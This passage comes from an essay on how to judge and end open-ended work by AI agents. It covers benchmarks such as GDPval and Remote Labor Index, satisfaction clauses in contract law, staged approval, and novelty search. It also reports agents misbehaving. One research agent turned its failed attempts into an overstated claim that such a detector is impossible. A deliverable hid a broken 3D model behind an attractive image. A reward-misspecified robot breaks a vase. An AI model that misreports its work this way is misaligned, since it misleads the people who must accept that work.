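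Comparison is therefore better suited to ranking agents over many tasks than to deciding when a single run should end. It is still an efficient way to choose among drafts within a run. A knockout tournament finds a winner among 30 drafts in 29 comparisons, and if the reader picks the wrong one of two very close drafts, the editor loses little.

Letting a single comparison with the reference story end the run is riskier. A draft whose score is 1 below the reference still has a 27 percent chance of beating it. If an agent submits five such drafts and each is judged independently, the chance that at least one wins is 79 percent.

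### How far experts agree

The psychologist Teresa Amabile faced a similar problem when she studied creativity, because she had no objective measure of it. In *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982) she proposed that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers, working independently, agree that it is. Her Consensual Assessment Technique puts this definition to work. In one of her studies, children made collages from coloured paper, and people with experience in art rated them. The technique has five conditions:

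1. Every judge knows the field, though they needn't all be equally expert.
2. The judges work alone, and the researcher gives them no definition of creativity and no training in how to agree.
3. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and how much they like the work, so the researcher can see whether "creative" means something different to them.
4. They rate the works against each other, not against the best work in the field.
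5. Each judge sees the works in a different random order.

The second condition is the opposite of how a rubric works, because Amabile's judges are not told what to look for. When they agree, they have recognised something for themselves. The professional evaluators in *Beyond Correctness* spent eight hours learning to apply shared criteria, so their agreement partly reflects the training.

Reliability in studies that use the technique usually falls between about 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. These figures describe the average of a whole panel, and two individual judges agree much less. If r is the typical correlation between two judges, the reliability of the average of k judges is

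R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, a single judge has a reliability of 0.3, a panel of three reaches 0.56, and a panel of ten reaches 0.81. The same experts can look unreliable alone but reliable as a group because their quirks partly cancel out.

The choice of judges matters too. In 2008 the psychologists James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues had ten experts and 106 non-experts rate the creativity of 205 poems. The non-experts were inconsistent with each other, and their ratings didn't match the experts'. This is a reason to be wary of replacing an expert panel with a cheaper crowd of non-experts. The study shows only that the two groups valued different things, not that the experts were right, and a magazine with a broad readership may care about what both groups value.

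For a completion contract, an expert panel has the same limitation as Bradley–Terry scores. Judges who rate works relative to one another can rank thirty drafts without deciding whether any should be printed. Ten judges who each spend fifteen minutes on every draft also need 75 hours in total. A panel is better suited to awarding a literary prize, or to testing the cheaper judge that will evaluate drafts day to day.

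### Experts compare AI work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison that uses professionals' work as the reference. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, journalists and engineers. Each task consists of a request, often with files, and the professional's work, which took about seven hours on average.

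For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took around 2,000 hours of expert time.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. Experts judged 47.6 percent of its work to be as good as or better than the professional's. It did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. A single preference between the two would combine appearance and accuracy, with whatever weight the grader happened to give each.

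Agreement between the experts was 71 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two graders who picked at random among the three outcomes would reach 56 percent, so 71 percent is well short of consensus, even among people with the same job looking at the same files. The graders may also have recognised some of the models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

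Researchers who can't pay for 2,000 hours use a model as the judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three model judges to compare work on GDPval tasks, and each pair of judges agreed 72.3 to 77.2 percent of the time. As with the literature reviews, agreement between models doesn't show that an expert would agree with them.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing work to further experts and asked how bad it was. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 percent of the ratings called the work bad or catastrophic, and in 23 percent the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. If a contract had required GPT-5 to match the professional, the client would have rejected all of this work, even though roughly 70 percent of it was usable.

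### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) addresses acceptance directly. It collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed, most of them for paying clients. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The typical project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some had taken more than 100 hours.

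The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, which often failed to capture whether a project was complete. In design work especially, a submission could satisfy every element of its rubric and still fall below professional standards. They replaced the rubrics with one overall question. An evaluator reads the brief, examines the freelancer's work and the agent's, and chooses one of three answers:

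- A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work as the commissioned work.
- A reasonable client would accept it, and it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work does.
- The same is true, and the agent's work is better overall.

Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third answer. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, far less than in GDPval, partly because evaluators can quickly spot a corrupted file or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one.

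Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time on this question, but only 56.9 percent of the time in a separate exercise where they chose between two agents' work or called a tie. High agreement on the first question was likely even by chance, because the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent and nearly every verdict was a refusal. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of the work would agree 95 percent of the time. The comparisons were also harder, because both works were usually bad in different ways. Evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9 percent of the time, and the rest of the disagreement involved ties. The gap is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people compare more reliably than they judge one work at a time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

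The agents have improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a 15.8 percent automation rate for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent on the 10 November ranking, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

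*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that agents can do a whole job. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, so the agent can't ask questions or revise after a complaint the way freelancers do.

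An employer can also be harder to please than a reasonable client. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on its own work and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks were different, but a commissioner shouldn't take 41 percent as her chance of being satisfied.

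The Center for AI Safety also tested whether a model could take over the evaluators' job. It built a judge that opened both pieces of work in real applications, and adjusted its threshold until it accepted about the same share of older agents' work as people did. The judge then assessed two models it hadn't seen before:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
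| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help someone choose an agent. In a completion contract, though, at least 65 percent of the work it accepted from GPT-5.5 and at least 56 percent from Opus 4.8 would have been false acceptances, even if it had accepted every piece that people accepted. A threshold calibrated on last year's agent may be wrong for this year's.

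### Acceptance as the completion condition

If no score or comparison settles whether the story is done, the contract can define it as done when the editor accepts it. People have long made such contracts with each other. A satisfaction clause makes payment depend on the buyer being satisfied, and American courts have had to decide what "satisfied" means.

A court can read the clause as requiring that the buyer honestly be satisfied, whatever anyone else thinks, or only that a reasonable person in the buyer's position would be. Section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, favors the second reading where it is practicable to judge what a reasonable person would think. If the contract clearly makes the buyer's own taste decisive, courts will generally follow it.

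The Michigan case *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878) involved personal taste. Gibson offered to have an enlarged portrait made from a small photograph of Cranage's dead daughter, and they agreed that Cranage could turn it down if he didn't like it. Cranage saw the portrait and refused it. Gibson tried to find out what was wrong but couldn't get a clear answer, so he sent the picture back to the artist for changes. Cranage refused to look at the new version until the trial, where he found the same faults in it.

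Gibson lost. The court accepted that the portrait might have been excellent and that Cranage perhaps ought to have been satisfied. But Gibson had agreed to let Cranage decide, and the court would not put its own judgement, or a jury's, in place of Cranage's.

A court took the other approach in *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), a dispute about aluminium walls for a General Motors factory. The contract gave the owner's representative the final decision and mentioned "artistic effect". He rejected the walls because their finish didn't look uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The court held that the parties probably hadn't meant to make payment for a factory wall depend on one person's taste. It therefore asked whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied, and the builder won.

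Even when acceptance depends on the buyer's personal taste, she must act in good faith. She may refuse a portrait for reasons everyone else finds silly if she really dislikes it, but she may not pretend to dislike it because she has run out of money or found a cheaper painter.

The same choice arises when someone commissions work from an agent. For the bakery's website, "a reasonable bakery owner would accept this" is probably a good enough standard, and someone other than the owner can apply it. This kind of standard lets the Remote Labor Index use evaluators who have never met the original client. They judge the work as a reasonable client would, so that their own preferences matter less. The wedding sonnet still needs its named reader, because no stand-in can fully replace her. For the magazine story, a colleague who knows the magazine could reject most of the bad drafts, but the editor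 has to make the final choice.

The legal comparison doesn't hold for who bears the cost of a refusal. Gibson bore the cost of the portrait Cranage refused, whereas the editor pays for every draft the agent writes, including those she refuses. She therefore has no reason to refuse in bad faith, but she may be tempted to accept too early because another round would take more money and time. Objections as vague as Cranage's would also hurt her, since the agent would have to guess what to change.

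### Quality that people can see but can't prove

Economists explain why such clauses exist by distinguishing observable quality from verifiable quality. Quality is observable if the people who made the contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider, such as a court. A writer and an editor may both know that a story is dull, but neither could prove it to a judge who had only the contract and the manuscript.

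A contract can be enforced only on what an outsider can verify, so the parties often write down something other than quality. They can specify the length and delivery date, or make payment depend on the editor's signature. A signature is easy to verify, and if the editor signs honestly, it reflects her judgement of the work's quality, which nobody could have put into words. In a completion contract, the outsider is the script or model that gives the verdict.

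| Task | Can the commissioner see the quality? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: faster checkout page | Yes | Yes, with the benchmark and tests |
| B: short story | Yes, once she has read it | Only the length, format and copying |
| C: the town's letters | Partly, because she sees the report but not what it leaves out | Only that quotations are accurate and the agent opened every letter |

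The commissioner's acceptance is most useful for the story. It isn't needed for the checkout page, and for the letters it confirms only that she likes what she was shown.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this branch of economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the reward that designers give an AI system to a contract. Contracts between people are almost always incomplete, because nobody foresees every situation, writing more terms takes effort, and courts can't verify everything the parties care about. The paper argues that designers should expect the same gaps in rewards.

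One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker's contract probably doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks around the vase. She knows that her employer would object, and that custom and the law add unwritten terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to learn and respect such terms, since better drafting alone will never cover everything.

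One unwritten term for the story might be that it shouldn't mock a writer the magazine publishes regularly. Today's language models have far more information about such customs than the robot in the example, and may well avoid this without being told. But the editor can't tell from the contract which unwritten terms the agent has understood, so she needs the chance to object when she sees the work.

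The economists' argument is also a reason not to give verifiable terms too much weight. When a contract rewards only the measurable part of a job, the worker has a reason to neglect the rest. If a contract's terms are twelve formatting rules and "a good story", the agent may spend most of its effort on the formatting.

### The commissioner's attention

Someone could object that acceptance only moves the problem to the commissioner. The contract no longer has to describe a good story, but she has to recognise one, and she can be charmed and has limited time.

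GDPval shows how much the time matters. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a model's work, and 404 minutes to do the task herself. Suppose she lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't as good as her own would be. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the chance that its work is good enough, and H the time she needs to do the task. GPT-5 needed less than five minutes and was good enough 39 percent of the time, which gives about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. With GPT-4o, at 12.5 percent, the total was about 464 minutes, so she would have done better to ignore the model. On these figures, review pays for itself only if w is above roughly 28 percent.

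The formula understates the models' value because it treats adequate work as useless if the expert's would have been better. It also leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that she misses. Newer models should have a higher w, and then most of the remaining cost is her reading time.

If the commissioner saves time by reading less carefully, her acceptance means less. Dotta (2026), who created the agent-management program Paperclip, says in the talk *What Does Done Even Mean?* that agents can finish work faster than people can check it. When a person has to sign off on everything, Dotta expects "verification theater", in which people approve work they haven't looked at.

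Attractive work can mislead even a client who inspects it. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who saw only the picture might have accepted the work and discovered the problem when she sent the model to a builder. The flat people in the soybean field also looked right from one side.

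Acceptance can fail, as the objection claims, and a contract whose only condition is "until the user is happy" invites failure. The commissioner can protect herself in a few simple ways. She should open the work before reading the agent's description of it, and look at the file she will actually use. She can also have a critic review the work first. The Center for AI Safety had a second agent review each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results. But the Center's own automated judge accepted far too much, so although a critic like this can filter out some bad drafts, the commissioner should decide for herself whether to accept the final one.

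### Approving the work in stages

The best answer to the objection is to ask for her judgement earlier, when there is less to read. Task B could have four stages:

| Stage | What the editor reads | Time | What her approval settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Five ideas, one paragraph each | 5 minutes | The premise |
| Opening | Two versions of the first page | 4 minutes | The voice and setting |
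| Draft | The whole story | 15 minutes | The plot, apart from the changes she asks for |
| Final version | The revised story | 15 minutes | Acceptance, which ends the run |

She spends 39 minutes if everything goes well, but the main saving comes when attempts fail. Suppose a story needs a good premise, voice and ending, and the agent has an even chance of getting each right, independently of the others. A complete draft then succeeds one time in eight, so she reads eight drafts on average, which takes two hours. If she can first approve the premise in one minute and the voice in three, she needs two attempts at each stage on average, for a total of 2 × (1 + 3 + 15) = 38 minutes. The agent also writes two full drafts on average instead of eight.

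The calculation assumes that an approval lasts, but the commissioner's criteria may change as she reads, as they did for the people marking named entities. A premise that sounded fine in a paragraph can also turn out to be too thin for 3,000 words. The contract should therefore let her reopen an earlier stage, and she should treat approval of the pitch as permission to continue, not as a promise to accept the story. Otherwise she may feel committed to a weak story because she approved its outline.

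Early approval can also remove good ideas that sound bad in summary. If the museum in Anthropic's experiment had had to approve a plan at the start, it might well have chosen an ordinary page over the walk-through galleries. An editor who wants surprises could approve two pitches, her favourite and one she doubts, and commission an opening page of each.

Adding more stages doesn't always help, because each one adds another request for a signature. Dotta recommends replacing the single "done" mark with a record of what the agent made, its claims about the work, the evidence, who has checked the work, who may approve it, the remaining risks and who acts next. For the story's second stage, the record might show that the editor has approved the voice, that nobody has checked the railway dates, and that the agent should now write the full draft. She can then see what she would be approving before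 she signs.

The agent also has to know what to do while it waits. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) distinguishes work that closes when the agent delivers it from work that stays open until other people have assessed or approved it. Programming products handle the second kind awkwardly. In Claude Code, the user could set the goal "the editor has written in this conversation that she accepts the story". The evaluator could check that, but until the editor answered, it would return "not yet met" and start another turn. The agent would either keep rewriting a draft she hadn't read or send empty replies until the software stopped the loop. In Codex, the model can mark a Goal only as complete or blocked, and neither status fits a finished draft awaiting an editor's decision.

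A contract with staged approval should therefore end each run at delivery and let the editor's answer start the next one. It should also specify what happens if she never answers. Some business contracts treat silence as acceptance after a fixed number of days, which protects a supplier who is waiting for payment. An agent isn't waiting for payment, so the story should stay marked as delivered but not accepted if she doesn't answer.

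For the letters in Task C, the commissioner could read a short report on the first 200 and choose which subjects the agent should follow through the other 1,800. This would keep the agent from writing twenty pages on a subject she doesn't care about, such as the weather, but she couldn't choose a subject that the report leaves out.

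## How to judge exploration

The commissioner of Task C can't ask about a subject that the agent's report leaves out, so she has to judge the search as well as the report. If she tests the agent with a question she can already answer, such as who owned the mill in 1840, a correct answer is weak evidence of what it would notice when nobody has told it what to look for. The agent may have searched for the word "mill", found the deed in a minute and read nothing else.

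In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley point out that researchers usually judge a search algorithm by whether it reaches an objective chosen in advance. They ask whether setting the objective has drawbacks of its own.

### A maze where heading for the goal fails

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measured that loss with simulated robots in mazes, each steered by a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm tests many networks, keeps the best scorers, and alters and combines them to make new ones. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out. This score misleads when a dead end passes near the goal, because a robot stuck there scores better than one that has started on the long way round.

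Novelty search ignores the goal when it scores the robots. It rewards a robot for stopping somewhere that earlier robots didn't. The novelty of a result x is its average difference from the k most similar earlier results:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th most similar earlier result, and dist measures how different two results are. With k = 3, differences of 1, 2 and 3 give a score of 2, while differences of 10, 12 and 14 give a score of 12. The algorithm stores the most novel results permanently, so a robot can't earn the same reward again by returning to a place others reached long ago.

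Lehman and Stanley compared novelty with closeness to the goal and with random scores. They also tried the hard maze with two of its outer walls removed.

| What the score rewards | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tried |

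In the hard maze, aiming for the goal worked no better than chance. Even in the medium maze, it took about three times as many trials as novelty search. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the difficulty grows with the ambition of the objective, because the score becomes a poorer guide to the next step. For example, an agent trying to find out who paid for the town's bridge might skip every letter about grain prices, although the money came from a grain merchant.

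The robot could take any path through the maze, but the goal was known. After each trial, the program checked whether the robot had reached the goal and, if so, ended the run. Task C has no such check, so although the experiment is a good reason not to guide or grade a search by its closeness to a goal, it doesn't show that looking for novelty alone will turn up anything valuable.

### Noise is also new

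A search that rewards novelty can produce many results that are new but useless. In one maze experiment, removing the outer walls let the robots wander into the empty space outside, where every stopping point was new but none helped them learn to get through the maze. Novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, too few to distinguish it from the ordinary method.

Lehman and Stanley reply that many tasks limit how many easy ways there are to do something new. In a closed maze, a robot soon runs out of easy places to stop and has to learn to steer. This holds for mazes, but an archive of letters has few such limits. The agent can count the rainy Tuesdays of 1871, then the rainy Wednesdays, then move on to 1872, without running out of easy new results.

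The definition of "different" also matters. When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the goal, two robots in opposite corners could look the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A rough grid of 16 squares worked much better, though it took about three times as many trials as exact positions. A coarse description can be enough if it distinguishes things that lead to different places. For the letters, a find's subject and the people involved are probably more useful for describing it than its length or how interesting it seems.

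### Keeping the best find of each kind

Quality-diversity methods address the noise objection by comparing the quality of results, but only among results of the same kind. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, comes from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses the features that define a kind and divides their possible values into cells, like squares on a map. The algorithm tests each new solution, assigns it to a cell, and keeps it if the cell is empty or if it is better than the solution already there, which it then replaces.

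For the letters, the map could have 80 cells, one for each combination of ten subjects and eight decades. The rainy Tuesdays would stay in the cell for weather in the 1870s until the agent found something better for it, such as a flood that closed the mill. The agent would never compare the rainy Tuesdays with the letter about the bridge, and a hundred more facts about rain could fill only the weather cells. The commissioner would get at most 80 finds, spread over the whole archive.

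She still needs a judge to compare the finds, and a minimum standard, because the best find in a dull cell may be worthless. Someone also has to draw the map before knowing which features matter. If two remarkable letters fall into the same cell, the map keeps only one, and a payment in the 1850s that explains a quarrel in the 1870s has no obvious place.

Cost is another obstacle. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations. A simulated robot can run tens of thousands of trials, but an agent that reads letters can't, because each comparison requires paying for a judge.

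### Four measures for the archive

The commissioner doesn't need to run an evolutionary algorithm to use these ideas. She can measure four things about the agent's exploration.

Coverage is the share of the material that the agent examined. It is the easiest measure to collect, because the software's record of tool calls shows which of the 2,000 letters the agent opened. But it is easy to overrate. An agent may open a letter and read only the first lines, and even full coverage of the letters leaves almost all of the 1,999,000 pairs of letters unexamined. Breaking coverage down by decade and writer helps, because 1,000 letters from one family are a poorer sample than 1,000 from the whole town.

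Distinctness is how different the finds are from each other. The judge sorts them by subject and works out the effective number of subjects:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the finds on subject i. If 20 finds are spread evenly over five subjects, D is 5. If 16 of them are about the weather and the other four subjects have one each, D is only about 2.2. The report covers five subjects in both cases, but in the second it reads like a report on two.

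Recall of planted finds is the share of deliberately planted discoveries that the agent reports. Before the run, someone who knows the period writes ten letters and slips them into a copy of the archive. One letter might accuse the schoolmaster of selling the school's coal. If the agent reports eight of the ten, its recall is 80 percent. No other measure on this list gives direct evidence about what the agent missed. With only ten letters the estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 44 to 97 percent. The letters also represent only the discoveries that somebody thought of. An agent could be good at finding scandals about schoolmasters but miss the kind of connection that reveals who paid for the bridge. Whoever planted the letters has to remove them afterwards so that their invented claims don't end up in the town's history.

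The last measure is how valuable the finds are to an expert. The town's historian reads the report and marks each find she would want to follow up. She can recognise that a dull-looking receipt settles an old argument, or that an exciting story was already published in 1920. However, her time is limited, and she sees only what the agent chose to report. She may also undervalue a find that doesn't fit what she already believes.

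### When the measures disagree

Suppose four agents each explore the archive and report 20 finds. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Letters opened | Effective number of subjects | Planted letters reported | Finds the historian would follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2,000 (100%) | 2.2 | 4 of 10 | 2 |
| Q | 900 (45%) | 15 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| R | 1,500 (75%) | 7 | 8 of 10 | 4 |
| S | 400 (20%) | 4 | 1 of 10 | 9 |

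Each agent comes first on one measure. P read the whole archive but noticed mostly the weather. Q produced the most varied list, but the items were trivia. R was the most reliable at spotting what the planter had in mind. S never saw most of the archive, but it came across the bridge money early, followed it through 400 letters and produced half of all the finds the historian wanted to pursue.

Comparing the measures can also explain a failure. P opened all ten planted letters but reported only four, so it had trouble recognising what mattered. If R opened eight and reported all eight, it missed only the two it hadn't opened. More time might help R find those two, but it wouldn't fix P's problem, because P had already opened all ten.

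Averaging the four columns would hide these differences. A commissioner writing an article would choose S, while one who must be fairly sure that the archive contains no evidence of some known type of fraud would choose R. The contract can set minimums for coverage and distinctness, since software and a judge can check them during the run. The planted letters work only if the agent doesn't know about them. The historian's opinion is closest to what the commissioner wants, but it arrives last.

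Four runs on one archive would also not show which agent explores better in general, because S may have opened the right box first by chance.

### When only the evaluator knows the goal

With planted letters, the evaluator knows what there is to find and the agent doesn't. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses the same setup on a larger scale. It puts an AI system into small turn-based games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

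The score depends on how many actions the system needs. If a competent first-time player needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, it scores

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 percent. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

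In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other harness preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares this with a score 34 points lower at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

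These scores show that models can work out the goal in an unfamiliar environment, though it was still reasonable in early 2026 to claim they couldn't. They also suggest that exploring well depends heavily on memory. An agent that has forgotten the payment in box 3 can't connect it with the complaint in box 40.

They are much weaker evidence about Task C. Each game has a designed goal and moves on when the player reaches it, whereas nothing in the archive signals that a letter matters. The scoring also penalizes every unnecessary action, but the agent might find the letter about the bridge on such a detour. Some of the progress may also be specific to this type of game. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and that it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

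### Do language models keep having the same ideas?

If a model's ideas are all alike, giving it more time adds little variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers were to 100 realistic open-ended requests, such as one for a social media page's motto. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. Software converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

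In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute how much the similarity scores prove. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. The researchers compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored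 above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

Nobody knows how often people would choose the river as a metaphor for time. It is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a crowd of human writers might usually choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

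Changing the prompt helps somewhat. When the prompt told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out much more. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Changing the prompt may have varied the wording more than the ideas.

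Anyone who measures distinctness with embeddings should therefore first check what similarity score the software gives two plainly different finds from the same archive. A cut-off of 0.8 could merge separate discoveries, and a set of finds with widely spread scores could be one discovery phrased twenty ways. Sorting the finds by subject is slower but safer. Agents from three companies also may not carry out three different searches. Two thousand letters give them more varied material than a one-line request does, so their finds may overlap less than the outputs in these experiments did, but the commissioner can easily count how many finds the agents share.

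### New, useful and surprising

A report can be graded for value and novelty together. *Caesar* (Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents an agent that explores the web by following links, keeps a map of the pages it visits and what it learns from them, and backtracks when a trail stops yielding anything. It then writes several drafts, each targeting weaknesses in the one before, and merges them. Three model judges scored the answers from 1 to 10 on how new, useful and surprising they were, with usefulness required in order to keep out noise.

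On five creative challenges, Caesar averaged 27.0 out of 30, and the best commercial research agent, Gemini 3 Deep Research, averaged 23.8. In a separate test, Caesar's score rose from 21.8 with 250 steps of web exploration to 24.9 with 1,000. The criteria need separate scores because one can rise while another falls. Between the first and third drafts, surprise rose from 6.2 to 8.0 and usefulness fell from 7.6 to 7.0. The merged version recovered the usefulness and kept most of the surprise.

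People preferred Caesar less strongly than the model judges did. On short summaries, the model judges gave Caesar 25.1 and Gemini 19.7, a very large gap. When 23 people compared summaries of equal length, they preferred Caesar's in 63 of 112 comparisons. Liang and colleagues count this as support, but if the raters had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The evidence that Caesar's answers are more creative therefore comes almost entirely from model judges, and in Tutone and colleagues' study, model judges gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity.

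### Two research projects that stopped exploring early

In the closest test of open-ended exploration so far, agents worked on real research questions, and people who had already spent months on those questions judged the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that processes tables of data is receiving a different kind of data from before. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model usage and separate credits for experiments.

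The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments and surveyed the literature to the authors' satisfaction. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with, and each project produced a minor finding that interested the authors.

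The agents explored too briefly. Kirgis and colleagues expected this from earlier trials, so they barred the agents from writing during the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours with three methods. It got a mildly positive result from the first, dropped the other two and settled on its approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests. It had 110 hours left but never tried another approach, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap".

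Both agents could check their model budget at any time, but they finished with more than half of it unspent. AI reviewers kept telling them the drafts weren't good enough and named many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

A simple loop didn't fix this. The researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a persistent goal and a loop that restarted the agent if it stopped early. This time the agent tried many hypotheses, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. The experiments were again too small, and the result wasn't new.

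Two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Stronger models have also come out since. But the early narrowing is visible in the logs, regardless of the grades. The researchers disagree about its cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame a tendency to stick to an existing belief.

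The agents had to hand in a paper and had no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this may have pushed one agent to turn its failures into a claim of impossibility. A contract for the town's letters can avoid this by letting the agent report that it found nothing in part of the archive, if it lists what it read and what it looked for.

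## When to stop if there is no finish line

Open-ended work often has to end before anyone has judged the result good, so its contract needs one rule for ending the run and another for certifying the work.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this distinction into software that runs agents in loops. A loop ends as DONE only if a separate check passes, and as HALT if the attempts run out first. During the work, one loop reported HALT on every run. Its limit on attempts worked correctly, but a missing setting made the agent program exit without doing anything.

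### Three stopping rules

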